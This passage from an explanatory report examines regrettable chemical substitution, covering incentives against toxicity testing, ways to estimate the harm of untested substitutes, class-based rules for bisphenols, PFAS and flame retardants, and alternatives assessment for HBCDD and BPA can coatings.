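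These counts measure attention rather than knowledge, because an article that measures a chemical in passing counts as much as a thorough review. They may also miss some articles on the neglected chemicals that used different registry numbers. But the gap is too large for such errors to explain much of it.

Grandjean and colleagues suggest some reasons why research clusters on a few chemicals, none of which depends on which chemical is most dangerous. Laboratories can measure metals cheaply with common instruments, supervisors steer students towards methods they already use, and specialists in a popular chemical cite one another.

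### Small tonnages and missing numbers

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, adds to the imbalance because it requires more data as a substance's annual sales rise, with the most extensive requirements above 1,000 tonnes. Dosunmu and colleagues point out that a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or on harm to development before birth. Tonnage is a reasonable stand-in for exposure when sales are stable, but not when a substitute is about to take over the original's market. BPS now sells in large enough volumes to fall under the most extensive requirements, but it reached those volumes by replacing BPA.

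A company may also test a substitute only for the harm that raised concerns about the original. A cancer test on a new solvent would not show whether it damages nerves.

When data are missing, regulators often act as if the harm were zero. *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report on how the EPA assesses risk, calls this a "missing default", an assumption that analysts make without stating it. With few exceptions, the EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste treated poorly studied chemicals as though they posed no risk that needed regulating.

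The agency does fill other gaps with explicit assumptions. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that the EPA has published the values it uses for workplace exposure and environmental releases when it lacks specific information about a new chemical, such as how much residue stays in equipment before cleaning. When the EPA set a safe dose for GenX, it added safety margins for missing studies. Gaps in the data can therefore make a chemical with some toxicity studies look worse, while a chemical with none may have no safe dose to compare exposures against. This gives the manufacturer of an unstudied chemical a reason not to pay for the first study.

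### Why a company might choose not to test

Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American liability law rewards companies for not testing. Someone who develops cancer and sues a manufacturer has to produce scientific research showing that the product can cause the illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. If it doesn't, and nobody else does, the case generally fails, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

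A company that does test its product takes a risk. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. The company may have to report bad results to regulators, who can demand more tests or restrict the product, and injured customers can use those results in court. Good results gain the company little, because most buyers already assume that products are safe and competitors selling the same chemical benefit without paying for the tests. Some courts excuse companies for harms that the best available testing could not have revealed, but a company whose testing falls slightly short of that standard can lose the protection and have its own research used against it.

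The incentive is weaker when the harm appears quickly or is a distinctive disease. Doctors could connect the cushion gluers' nerve damage to 1-bromopropane much more easily than they could trace a cancer to a chemical used 20 years earlier.

Wagner supports the argument with estimates that the US National Research Council published in 1984:

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity data |
|---|---|
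| Drugs and other ingredients of medicines | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made a year | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 82% |

Far more data existed on drugs and pesticides, which generally needed approval before sale, than on ordinary industrial chemicals. This is good evidence that companies test more when the law requires it, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits stops them from testing, because the expense of testing alone could explain the gap. The figures are also more than 40 years old, and both American and European law now require more data.

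In a 2004 article summarised in the Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, Wagner argues that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public studies that suggest their activities are harmful. AI developers may be similarly tempted to test or disclose less if publishing a worrying result leads to regulation that rivals avoid by disclosing less.

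### When the bias favours old products

Grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market from rules for new ones, can instead favour older products. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argues that American law was harder on new risks than on old ones. Regulators had to find and pay for evidence that an old product was harmful, and sales continued in the meantime. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show that benzene posed a "significant risk" before tightening its standard. If a new product needed a licence, the company had to prove safety at its own expense and could not sell the product until the licence was granted.

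Huber gives the example of aspartame, a sweetener that waited ten years for approval while saccharin stayed on sale under a special act of Congress despite concerns about its safety. The FDA could not lawfully approve aspartame on the sole ground that it was safer than saccharin. Huber attributes this double standard to politics. People who use an existing product complain when they lose it, but those who would have benefited from a product that never went on sale don't know what they missed.

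The direction of the overall bias depends mainly on whether the substitute needs permission before sale. Users tend to stay with the old product when permission is required, as under the rules that exempt old cigarettes but not vapes. Otherwise, the less-studied substitute has the advantage, as BPS did in till receipts.

A product can also be both old and poorly studied, as 1-bromopropane was when factories began to spray it, and it then benefits from both. American law required some review of new industrial chemicals, but not full licensing. Companies had to notify the EPA before making them, but Wagner reports that only about 17% of the notices contained any data on long-term safety. The EPA could look for similarities to known toxins, and it restricted about a tenth of the chemicals in some way.

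### Estimating the harm of an untested product

Regulators can estimate a product's likely harm without waiting for proof or assuming it is safe. In Bayesian reasoning, an analyst gives each possible level of harm a starting probability, based on similar products, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives.

In an invented example, a well-studied cleaner causes 10 injuries per million uses. There is so much evidence about it that data on similar cleaners would hardly change the estimate. Nobody has tested a related cleaner, but chemists have tested others in the same family. Half of them caused 1 injury per million uses, 30% caused 10 and 20% caused 40. If the untested cleaner is typical of the family, its expected harm is

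$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 11.5$$

injuries per million uses. It has an even chance of being far safer than the studied cleaner and only a one-in-five chance of being worse, but the worst outcome is bad enough to make its expected harm higher.

A cautious regulator could add a margin for uncertainty, such as one standard deviation. This measures how widely the possible values spread around the average, and here it is 14.8. The table compares three rules, assuming that everyone who loses access to the studied cleaner switches to its relative.

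| How the regulator treats the untested cleaner | Assumed injuries per million uses | Apparent effect of banning the studied cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| As harmless until proven otherwise | 0 | 10 fewer injuries |
| As average for its family | 11.5 | 1.5 more injuries |
| As average plus one standard deviation | 26.3 | 16.3 more injuries |

If only 60% of users switched to the untested cleaner, it would have to cause more than 16.7 injuries per million uses for the ban to increase total injuries. A regulator who used the family average would then support the ban, while one who added the margin would still oppose it.

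Using the family average minimises expected injuries if the probabilities are right. Adding a margin makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a chemical that stays in groundwater for decades. If regulators routinely added a margin, they would penalise new products instead of studied ones.

### Are untested products safer on average?

The main objection is that scientists don't choose what to study at random. They may study a product because many people use it or because they already suspect it of causing harm. Untested products could then be safer on average, so assuming they cause as much harm as the average tested product would be unfair.

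Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, analysed just over 500 substances that the US National Toxicology Program had tested on animals, and 259 of them showed some evidence of causing cancer. This doesn't mean that half of all untested chemicals would do the same, because government agencies nominated the substances for testing, presumably for a reason. The programme later classed only 89 of the 259 as known or probable human carcinogens. Manuppello and Willett worked for PETA, an animal-rights group that opposes such experiments, but their point that animal tests can give false alarms is another reason not to use the raw figure.

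There is less support for the claim that widely used chemicals are studied more. The National Research Council estimated that chemicals made in large volumes were no more likely to have toxicity data than those made in small volumes. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, has since tied testing requirements to tonnage, so the objection may be stronger in Europe today. Even so, inexpensive instruments and academic habit explain some of the clustering that Grandjean and colleagues found. The EPA's thirteen priority chemicals also attracted little research despite official concern.

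Suppose chemists in the invented example had tested the most suspicious cleaners first, so that fairer probabilities for the untested one are 70%, 20% and 10%. Its expected harm falls from 11.5 to 6.7 injuries per million uses, and banning the studied cleaner now prevents an expected 3.3 injuries per million uses. The objection can therefore reverse the decision, but it doesn't justify assuming that the untested cleaner causes no harm. A regulator who assumed that would expect the ban to prevent about three times as many injuries.

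How far to lower the estimate depends on what replaces the studied product. BPA's record is a poor guide to the acrylic coatings in food cans but a much better one to structural analogues such as BPS. Wagner cites a case in which a hair-dye ingredient known to cause mutations was replaced by a close relative that also caused them.

### Making companies produce the data

The most direct remedy is to require evidence before sale. The EU calls this "no data, no market", but REACH applies it only weakly to substances sold in small amounts. Dosunmu and colleagues want fuller data, at any tonnage, on substitutes for restricted chemicals and other substances of very high concern. Companies could start with computer models and other quick screening methods, as some pesticide makers already do.

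Even an imperfect test can be useful. Suppose a screening test flags 90% of the cleaners that cause 40 injuries per million uses, half of those that cause 10, and 10% of those that cause 1. With the fairer probabilities, a flag raises the untested cleaner's expected harm from 6.7 injuries per million uses to about 18, and a pass lowers it to about 2.7. A regulator who allows the switch only after a pass can expect about 4.6 injuries per million uses overall, 2.1 fewer than if the switch were made without a test.

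At 50 million uses a year, the test prevents about 100 injuries annually. At 100,000 uses, it prevents about one every five years and may not be worth the cost. This is a good argument for linking data requirements to volume, as REACH does, but the requirements should be based on the volume a substitute is likely to reach, not its starting volume. Regulators may not recognise a substitute in time, because a company can register a chemical for one purpose and later sell it for another.

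Testing also takes time, during which people keep using the original product. In the example, a year's delay leads to 3.3 additional injuries per million annual uses, and the benefits of testing take about 19 months to offset them. Government cancer studies typically took six to eight years. If a six-year study were no more accurate than the screening test, its benefits would take almost ten more years to offset the injuries from the delay. Regulators can avoid the delay by allowing sales while tests continue, but users may then switch before the results arrive, as happened with GenX.

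The expense can also keep good products off the market. Huber imagines a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn $19 million but needs $20 million of tests, so its maker would never apply. High fixed costs also favour products with large markets over specialised ones. Graduated testing would reduce this problem. According to Wagner, the National Research Council identified 33 tests for a thorough assessment, but thought one or two could provide a basic screening.

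Huber proposed letting regulators compare a new product with the one it would replace. This would remove some of the bias towards old products, but regulators would still need data on the new one. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) instead proposes changing liability law so that companies have to investigate harms they have chosen not to look into. That could produce data without a licensing system, though the threat of a lawsuit is less predictable than a list of required tests.

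Regulators could also assume that an untested product is as harmful as the average of similar products. Companies that expected their products to do better than that would then have a reason to test them, and companies that didn't test would no longer benefit from having their products treated as harmless. But this works only if regulators correctly identify which products are similar.

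## Regulating whole classes at once

Class-based regulation restricts related chemicals together instead of waiting for evidence on each one. This makes sense if an untested chemical is likely to be about as harmful as its relatives. It addresses the fourth premise, that the law does not reach the substitute in time. If the EU's limit on BPA in till receipts had also covered BPS, manufacturers could not have replaced BPA with BPS. Its success depends on which chemicals the regulator counts as related and on what users choose once the whole group is restricted.

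### Where to draw the line

The simplest way to define a class is by structure. The EU's food-packaging rules define a bisphenol as two phenol rings linked by a single bridging atom. A chemist can apply that definition to an untested molecule. A class based on persistence includes chemicals that last for a very long time, regardless of their other properties. A class based on biological action includes chemicals that do the same damage in the same way, such as the phthalates that disrupt male hormones before birth, so placing a chemical in it requires at least some testing.

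Legislators can also define a class of chemicals by what they are used for. Since 2020 California has banned the sale of new furniture, mattress foam and many children's products that contain more than small amounts of most flame retardants. The ban covers many flame retardants that contain no bromine or chlorine.

Regulators fill data gaps within a class by read-across, which means inferring an untested chemical's hazards from data on similar ones. An assessor needs a reason to expect the same effect, such as a shared breakdown product. Ideally, a quick laboratory test supports that reason before the assessor applies any results to the untested chemical. The inference from BPA to BPS is good because both have the rings that cause the harmful effect, and cell tests confirm the effect.

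### Flame retardants: 14 classes instead of one

In 2015 consumer and health groups petitioned the CPSC, the US consumer-safety regulator, to act against organohalogen flame retardants, which contain bromine or chlorine bonded to carbon. The petition covered those that manufacturers mix into a material without bonding them to it, in furniture, mattresses, children's products and the casings of electronics. In 2017 the commission voted 3–2 to grant the petition. It published non-binding guidance asking manufacturers to stop adding these chemicals, and asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to assess such a large group.

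A National Academies committee concluded that organohalogen flame retardants were too varied to assess as one class. *Organohalogen Flame Retardants Used in Consumer Products Cannot Be Assessed for Hazards* (2019) announced 14 subclasses instead, based on structure, physical and chemical properties, and predicted biological activity. The committee expected this approach to be cheaper and more efficient than evaluating each chemical separately.

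Regulating by these subclasses would not have prevented the substitutions in sofas. pinfa's *Hazard assessment of organohalogen flame retardants* lists many such subclasses, and PentaBDE belongs to the diphenyl ethers. Chlorinated tris belongs to the organophosphates, and TBPH, an ingredient of Firemaster 550, belongs to the phthalates. Even DBDPE, which has nearly the same structure as DecaBDE, is not a diphenyl ether, because it has a carbon bridge. A ban on the whole diphenyl ether subclass in 2004 would have left all of these replacements on sale.

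The committee designed the subclasses for assessing hazards, so the CPSC could still ban several together if the evidence on each supported it. CPSC staff began collecting evidence subclass by subclass, but by 2025, ten years after the petition, the CPSC had not proposed a ban.

California's law covers chlorinated tris, TBPH and DBDPE because it regulates chemicals by their use as flame retardants. But such a broad rule was feasible only because the state's new smoulder test had already removed the need for retardants in furniture.

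### Bisphenols: a broad family with a narrow ban

The EU has been more selective with bisphenols. In a screening published in 2022, ECHA and national authorities assessed 148 bisphenols and related substances and concluded that more than 30, roughly a fifth, needed restriction because they might disrupt hormones or harm reproduction. Some of the others could not be cleared without more data, but the screening gives little support for banning everything with a bisphenol structure.

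Regulation 2024/3190, the EU's ban on BPA in materials that touch food, uses a similar two-step test. It defines bisphenols by structure, but besides BPA it bans only those, such as BPS, that the EU has formally classified as "hazardous". A bisphenol is hazardous in this sense if the evidence that it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or disrupts human hormones, is good enough for the top categories. The ban does not yet cover other bisphenols, but it will apply automatically to any that the EU later classifies as hazardous.

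This shortens the delay because lawmakers no longer have to write a new packaging rule for each bisphenol. But someone still has to produce the evidence on each chemical and take it through classification, which can take years. A manufacturer could still choose a little-studied bisphenol for a can coating, but it would be taking a commercial risk because a single classification could make the coating illegal.

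The regulation still allows manufacturers to use BPA to make certain filtration membranes, and a BPA-based ingredient in the coatings of very large tanks. Most single-use packaging had to comply by July 2026, which is too recent for good evidence on what replaced the BPA.

### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

The most ambitious attempt is a proposal to restrict PFAS, which authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted to ECHA in January 2023 and revised in 2025. It covers any substance with at least one carbon atom bonded to three fluorine atoms, or two if the carbon is within a chain, as long as that carbon has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) puts the number of substances at more than 10,000. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")*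 (2026) estimates that companies make and use over 1,400 of them.

The definition covers PFOA, GenX, the plastic in non-stick pans and the antidepressant fluoxetine. It also covers TFA, the two-carbon acid building up in rainwater, which the EPA's narrower working definition excludes. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that wrote it, meant the definition to describe chemistry, not to identify harmful substances or recommend how governments should regulate them.

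A product would break the rule if it contained more than 25 parts per billion of any one PFAS, 250 parts per billion of measurable PFAS combined, or 50 parts per million of PFAS in total, including polymers. The ban would start 18 months after the law took effect. Many uses would get another 5 or 12 years, and active ingredients in medicines and pesticides would be exempt indefinitely.

ECHA's two scientific committees agreed on restricting PFAS as a group but disagreed about these exemptions. The risk committee, which assesses dangers to health and the environment, adopted its final opinion in March 2026. It preferred a nearly complete ban, partly to avoid regrettable substitution, and the only use-specific exemptions it supported were for protective equipment. It estimated that a full ban would cut emissions over 30 years by 96%, or about 3.3 million tonnes. With the proposed exemptions,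 the cut would be 76%, allowing about 700,000 tonnes more emissions.

The socio-economic committee, which weighs costs against benefits, supported many more exemptions in its draft opinion that month, including most medical devices and several uses in semiconductors. But it opposed an unlimited exemption for active ingredients because nobody had assessed the effects of banning them. Both committees left eight sectors without a detailed evaluation, including military uses, printing and machinery, and the draft recommended exempting these sectors until they are evaluated.

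The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, nearly five and a half years after the process formally began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee still supports a ban with justified exemptions. ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) notes that the ban is not yet law. ECHA will send both opinions to the European Commission by the end of the year, the Commission will write the restriction, and member states will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is planned for early 2027. If it took effect at the end of that year, the general ban would begin in mid-2029 and the longest time-limited exemptions for particular uses would run until 2041.

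Meanwhile, the EU continues to restrict smaller groups. Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026) describes a new regulation that adds perfluorinated carboxylic acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to the EU's list of persistent organic pollutants. The regulation covers a family of long-chain substitutes at once, but not GenX or the shorter chains that manufacturers have been moving to.

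### The argument for treating PFAS as one class

In *Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (2020), Kwiatkowski, Andrews and colleagues base their case first on the well-supported point that nearly all PFAS either persist for a very long time or break down into other PFAS that do. The proposal would have left out a few subgroups that its drafters considered fully degradable, but the risk committee thought there was too little evidence to exclude them.

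Persistent chemicals build up in the environment much as PFOA does in the body. If emissions are steady, the amount of a chemical with an environmental half-life of one month levels off at about six weeks' worth of emissions. With a half-life of 100 years, the amount keeps growing for centuries, towards about 145 years' worth. Any harm discovered during that time would be very hard to undo.

The argument is weaker for the next claim, that PFAS are harmful. Many of the PFAS studied so far do cause harm, but researchers have studied only a small and probably unrepresentative share of the class. Toxicity also varies enormously. The EPA's safe daily dose for PFBS, the replacement in 3M's stain repellents, is about 10,000 times its current one for PFOA. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that persistence, the tendency of many PFAS to accumulate, and the known hazards are together enough to justify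 acting on the class. That is reasonable if the effects of waiting are irreversible, but it is a judgment about how to act under uncertainty and does not show that a typical PFAS is as harmful as PFOA.

The risk committee makes the same judgment when it uses emissions to represent risk. Its 96% and 76% figures are measured by weight, so a tonne of one PFAS counts the same as a tonne of another. The exemptions would allow 700,000 more tonnes of emissions, but the share of harm from those emissions could be much larger or smaller than their share of the weight.

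The last part of the argument is that regulators can't keep up if they regulate one chemical at a time. Dosunmu and colleagues note that the Stockholm Convention listed PFOA ten years after PFOS. Even if regulators could deal with 20 PFAS a year, they would need 70 years to cover the 1,400 in use, and companies could meanwhile keep switching to those not yet regulated. This is the most convincing step, and the history of PFOA and GenX supports it, but it is an argument for regulating PFAS in smaller groups as well as in a single large one.

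### Banning the safe members

The main objection to a class rule is that it also bans chemicals that do little harm. Makers of fluoropolymers, such as the plastic in non-stick pans, say the PFAS proposal would do this. Fluoropolymer molecules are very large and mostly inert, so they do not easily enter cells or dissolve in water. The risk committee accepted that there was limited evidence that they are toxic or build up in living things. A German agency helped write the proposal, but the German government wants fluoropolymers treated separately and appears to reject a grouped ban, according to a summary of its strategy by LexBlog (2026).

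The committee included fluoropolymers mainly because of how they are made and disposed of. Factories release smaller PFAS while making the plastic, as the GenX plant on the Cape Fear River did, and waste may release more, along with tiny plastic particles. This is a good reply to the claim that the plastic is harmless in a pan, but it doesn't settle whether a ban is better than strict limits on factory emissions. The socio-economic committee thought an exemption for production under such limits was likely to be justified, but the risk committee lacked the information to say what the limits should be.

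A ban could also be very expensive. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee, also described by LexBlog, estimated that a restriction would cost €562.8 billion in the first year, or about 3% of the EU's annual output. It found low or moderate potential for substitution in aerospace, defence, semiconductors and green technologies. But these are some of the uses most likely to be exempted, so the figure is a better argument for exemptions than against any restriction. Pollution also adds €52 billion to €84 billion a year to European healthcare costs, according to an estimate cited by Huppe (2026) in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*.

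### When relatives differ

Read-across can be badly wrong even for very similar molecules. Gray and colleagues (2000) gave pregnant rats several phthalates and examined their male offspring. DEHP, a common plastic softener, disrupted the pups' sexual development. DOTP did not, although it contains the same atoms and differs only in where two side chains attach to a ring. A rule that banned both because of their similar structures would have banned one of the better substitutes, since DOTP has become an important replacement for DEHP.

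Read-across can also miss a hazard like that of n-hexane, which injured California's mechanics. Pentane and heptane each differ from n-hexane by only one carbon atom, but the liver makes far less nerve poison from them. An assessor who had data only on those two could easily have passed n-hexane as safe. Read-across is more reliable when scientists know how a chemical does its damage, but for many untested substances they don't.

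### Leaving the class

Users may also switch to a substance outside the class, one that regulators know even less about. The Food Packaging Forum reports that in 2022 the OECD looked at replacements for long-chain PFAS in paper food packaging. Some were short-chain PFAS, which a class ban would cover, but others came from different chemical families. For most of the alternatives, information on hazards was poor or not public. 1-Bromopropane similarly spread as a replacement for whole families of ozone-depleting solvents.

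In an invented example, a chemical does 10 units of harm per use. If a government bans only that chemical, 80% of its use moves to a related chemical in the same class and 20% moves to a product outside the class. If the government bans the whole class, 80% of the use moves to the outside product and 20% stops altogether. The table shows how harmful the outside product can be before the class ban becomes worse than the single ban. It leaves out people who already used the related chemical.

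| Harm per use of the relative | Class ban is better if the outside product does less than |
|---|---|
| 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

When the relative is nearly as bad as the original, the class ban is better even if the outside product is somewhat worse than both. When the relative is fairly safe, the class ban helps only if the outside product is about as safe. If nobody can stop using this kind of product, the outside product has to be safer than the relative. A class rule is therefore most useful where the relatives share a hazard and people can do without the product, as with flame retardants in sofas. It is riskiest where the chemicals in the class vary in hazard and people still need a product that does the same job.

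### Essential uses

One reply to these objections is to ban the class but exempt uses that society needs. The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1992 its members agreed that a use was essential only if it had no acceptable alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society.

Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues applied the idea of essential use to PFAS in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (2019). They put ski wax and dental floss among the uses that society can do without. They found that most firefighting foams served an important function but had substitutes. They counted certain medical devices and protective clothing for workers as essential, at least until someone develops an alternative.

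This makes a class ban much easier to defend, because regulators no longer have to prove that every member of the class is dangerous, only that the use isn't worth the risk. If a particular PFAS in ski wax turns out to be harmless, the ban will only have made some skiers slightly slower. People are also less likely to switch to something worse, because many who lose an inessential product can do without it.

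The reply is less helpful for essential uses, which still need a substitute eventually. Asthma inhalers were exempt from the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons for years. By the time the exemptions ended, many manufacturers had switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The switch probably wasn't a mistake, but it left many inhalers dependent on another class of harmful chemicals.

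People also disagree about what is essential. The socio-economic committee considered an exemption for PFAS-based strings on professional musicians' instruments and said that it "could be justified", depending on how much policymakers value culture. ChemSec's *The PFAS shock marks the beginning of the end for forever chemicals* argues that exemptions should be narrow, temporary and limited to uses where PFAS is critical for society. The committee instead compares the cost of banning each use with the emissions avoided, and doesn't consider a lack of alternatives enough by itself to justify an exemption. A profitable but frivolous use could do better on that test than an essential use with high emissions.

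### Does it work?

There is little direct evidence that class rules reduce regrettable substitution. One of the closest tests is Switzerland's simultaneous ban on BPA and BPS in receipts, which ruled out BPS, the most obvious bad substitute for BPA. But the ban covered only two chemicals rather than a whole class, and it doesn't show whether the developers that replaced them are safer. Americans' exposure to DiNP fell after California listed it, which suggests that covering a substitute reduces its use, though California had already listed the phthalate it had replaced.

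The EU's first neonicotinoid restrictions covered only part of the group, so French maize farmers could still use thiacloprid. France's later ban on the whole group would have prevented this, but it also covered acetamiprid, which is far less lethal to honey bees.

Dosunmu and colleagues based their recommendations partly on interviews with 31 people from industry, government, universities and other organisations, but interviews can't show how well these measures would work.

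Better evidence may come from PFAS rules already in force. *EU packaging regulation enters into force* (Houba, 2026) reports that limits on PFAS in food packaging began to apply across the EU in August 2026. Researchers could now test pizza boxes and burger wrappers to see what has replaced PFAS, and compare the results with packaging from countries that restrict only a few of these chemicals. They would have to look for unfamiliar substances as well as PFAS, because testing only for fluorine would make any switch away from PFAS look like a success.

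A class rule also needs enforcing. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of EU countries carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law. Even if a wider ban covered every substitute, some could stay on sale in those countries, as unauthorised vapes do in the United States.

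## Assessing the alternatives before restricting a product

A class ban can stop manufacturers from switching to a close relative of the original chemical, but it doesn't help them find something safer. Alternatives assessment is meant to do that through a structured comparison of the possible replacements for a hazardous product before anyone chooses one. It works best for hazards that scientists already know how to test for, and less well when there are few data on the replacements. People also keep using the original product during the assessment.

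### The procedure

The National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) draws on ten earlier methods and sets out 13 steps, some of them optional. Assessors begin by defining what the chemical does, because a replacement only has to do that job. Cushion factories, for example, needed a way to hold foam together, which a water-based glue might do as well as one made with another solvent. If the product works without the chemical, as sofas do without flame retardants, the manufacturer can leave it out.

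How assessors define the problem also determines which replacements they consider. For example, DecaBDE counts as a possible alternative if they set out to replace only PentaBDE, but not if they set out to replace all PBDEs.

Before comparing alternatives, the organisation writes down what it will count as "safer" and how it will handle trade-offs and missing data. The National Research Council treats these choices as value judgments, not scientific findings. Its minimum standard is that the replacement should normally be no worse on the harm that prompted the search and should do less harm overall. Settling the rules first makes it harder for a company to pick a favourite and then adjust the criteria to suit it.

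Assessors then list other chemicals, materials and designs, and drop those that plainly won't work. They should not drop a promising option merely because it lacks data that someone could collect later. Next, they use inexpensive measurements, such as how easily each chemical evaporates or dissolves, to help predict whether people will breathe it in and where it will end up in the environment.

The hazard comparison has to cover the full range of harms to people and wildlife, not only the one that prompted the search. Assessors also compare exposure, and the Council accepts a comparison based on hazard alone only if people would be exposed to similar amounts in similar ways. Assessors could not safely have assumed this for GenX, which moves through water more easily than PFOA. They also consider harm at other stages of the product's life, such as manufacturing and landfill disposal.

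Assessing performance and cost is optional in this framework, partly because a regulator may not have the information. Someone still has to check them, because people may use more of a replacement that works badly, as some English farmers did with pyrethroid sprays.

Finally, the organisation chooses a replacement, plans the change and monitors the results. If no option is acceptable, the next step is research. For 1-bromopropane, monitoring could have meant testing the air in the first few workshops to adopt it.

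The Council lists new materials and designs among the options but says that the framework does not focus on them. This is an important weakness, because they may be the better solution.

### Replacing HBCDD in insulation

The EPA used a similar procedure for HBCDD, a brominated flame retardant that builds up in living things and is very toxic to aquatic life. More than 95% of it went into polystyrene insulation for buildings. For *Flame Retardant Alternatives for Hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD)* (2014), the agency worked with companies, academics and environmental groups. The group considered many chemicals but found only three that worked in the foam under the manufacturing processes then in use, and all three contained bromine.

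One was a large polymer, a long chain of repeated units. The other two were smaller molecules derived from TBBPA, another brominated retardant.

| Hazard | HBCDD | Brominated polymer | The two TBBPA derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Harm to development | High | Low | Moderate |
| Harm to reproduction | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Eye irritation | Very low | Moderate | Low |
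| Toxicity to aquatic life | Very high | Low | Low |
| Persistence | High | Very high | High or very high |
| Build-up in living things | Very high | Low | High |

Some of the good ratings that make the polymer the obvious choice from this table were predictions. The EPA reasoned that the molecule was too large for the body to absorb easily and unlikely to escape from the foam. The agency had so few measurements for one of the TBBPA derivatives that it relied on data from the other. It also warned that tests in water may be a poor guide to chemicals that barely dissolve and may settle in sediment instead.

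The agency acknowledged that the polymer was persistent and that nobody knew how it would behave in the environment over the long term. The Green Science Policy Institute, which campaigns against harmful chemicals, responded to the draft in *HBCD alternatives assessment* (2013) and asked how the EPA could call such a chemical safer. It noted that DecaBDE had also seemed too large to be absorbed, until researchers found that it could be, and that it could be transformed into more toxic compounds. It also objected that the draft left out the hazardous ingredients used to make the polymer and the dust that workers breathe when they cut the foam.

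Christoph Koch and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen later tested how the polymer breaks down. After exposing it to ultraviolet light for three hours, they detected 75 breakdown products, eight of them containing bromine, according to Technology Networks' *Environmentally friendly flame retardants could degrade into harmful compounds*. Heating it for 36 weeks produced only seven, one with bromine. The science magazine Eos reported that the temperature was 60°C, which the researchers thought attic insulation could reach on a summer day. DowDuPont, which made the polymer, replied that the team should have studied it inside polystyrene foam, where it may break down differently. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the polymer is stable in the foam.

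The toxicity results so far are fairly reassuring. In *Investigating the photolytic degradation of novel monomeric and polymeric brominated flame retardants*, mixtures of the breakdown products did not affect green algae but immobilised water fleas at high concentrations. In a review, Koch and his supervisor, Bernd Sures, found almost no short-term toxicity but thought that long-term toxicity might matter. They called the polymer an "important step towards environmentally safer" retardants, as quoted in BSEF's *New Study Demonstrates Safe Use of Brominated Polymeric Flame Retardant* (2019). BSEF represents bromine producers and had good reason to choose a favourable quotation, but Koch and Sures were also the polymer's most prominent critics.

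Their optimism applied to insulation that people dispose of properly. In the Green Science Policy Institute's *Bigger not always better for toxic chemicals*, Koch put production at more than 26,000 tonnes a year and noted that even a 1% loss would matter over several years. That loss would be a large amount, about 260 tonnes from each year's production, but a comparison with HBCDD also requires knowing how much HBCDD would have escaped from the same foam.

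The evidence on two other brominated polymers, of a type common in electronics, is more worrying. Environmental Health News' *Supposedly “safe” flame retardants become more toxic when they break down* reports that they broke down into at least 76 smaller products, many of which researchers found around electronic-waste sites in China. Relatively low levels disrupted development in laboratory tests. These results don't transfer directly to the insulation polymer, but they are a good reason to test its breakdown products for long-term effects. Inside Climate News' *A ‘Trojan Horse’ for Toxic Chemicals* reports that American and European law exempts polymers from the main rules on toxic chemicals, partly to encourage safer alternatives. Despite this exemption, a special rule the EPA issued in 2013 requires companies to notify it before making certain forms of the insulation polymer.

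On current evidence, the polymer is probably an improvement on HBCDD. The assessment's bigger failing is that the EPA listed other kinds of insulation but did not compare them with polystyrene. It therefore identified the best of three brominated flame retardants, but another kind of insulation may be better than polystyrene treated with any of them.

### Designing out a known hazard

The can coating that kept epoxy but replaced BPA is a more targeted example. Valspar, an American coatings company, looked for an ingredient to form the resin without acting like oestrogen. It chose tetramethyl bisphenol F (TMBPF), which has the same two phenol rings as BPF, plus four small methyl groups beside the parts of the molecule that would otherwise help it bind to the oestrogen receptor. Valspar gave samples to outside scientists, including Ana Soto of Tufts University, a prominent critic of BPA. In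 a study published in 2017, her team found no oestrogen-like activity in TMBPF or in extracts from the coating.

This is a good result because the company tested for the hazard that had made BPA controversial and let a sceptic check its findings. A ban on every chemical with a bisphenol structure would have excluded the coating. But screening for hormonal activity can't rule out other hazards, and later laboratory work found that TMBPF could kill stem cells. It is unclear whether people absorb enough TMBPF from cans for that to matter.

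### What happens when the law requires an assessment

Under REACH, the most hazardous substances can go on an authorisation list. After a set date, a company may use a listed substance only with permission, and its application must include an analysis of the alternatives. This process can give companies time to switch to an alternative. The general deadline for HBCDD was August 2015, but the EU allowed a group of polystyrene makers to keep using it until August 2017 while supplies of the replacement polymer caught up.

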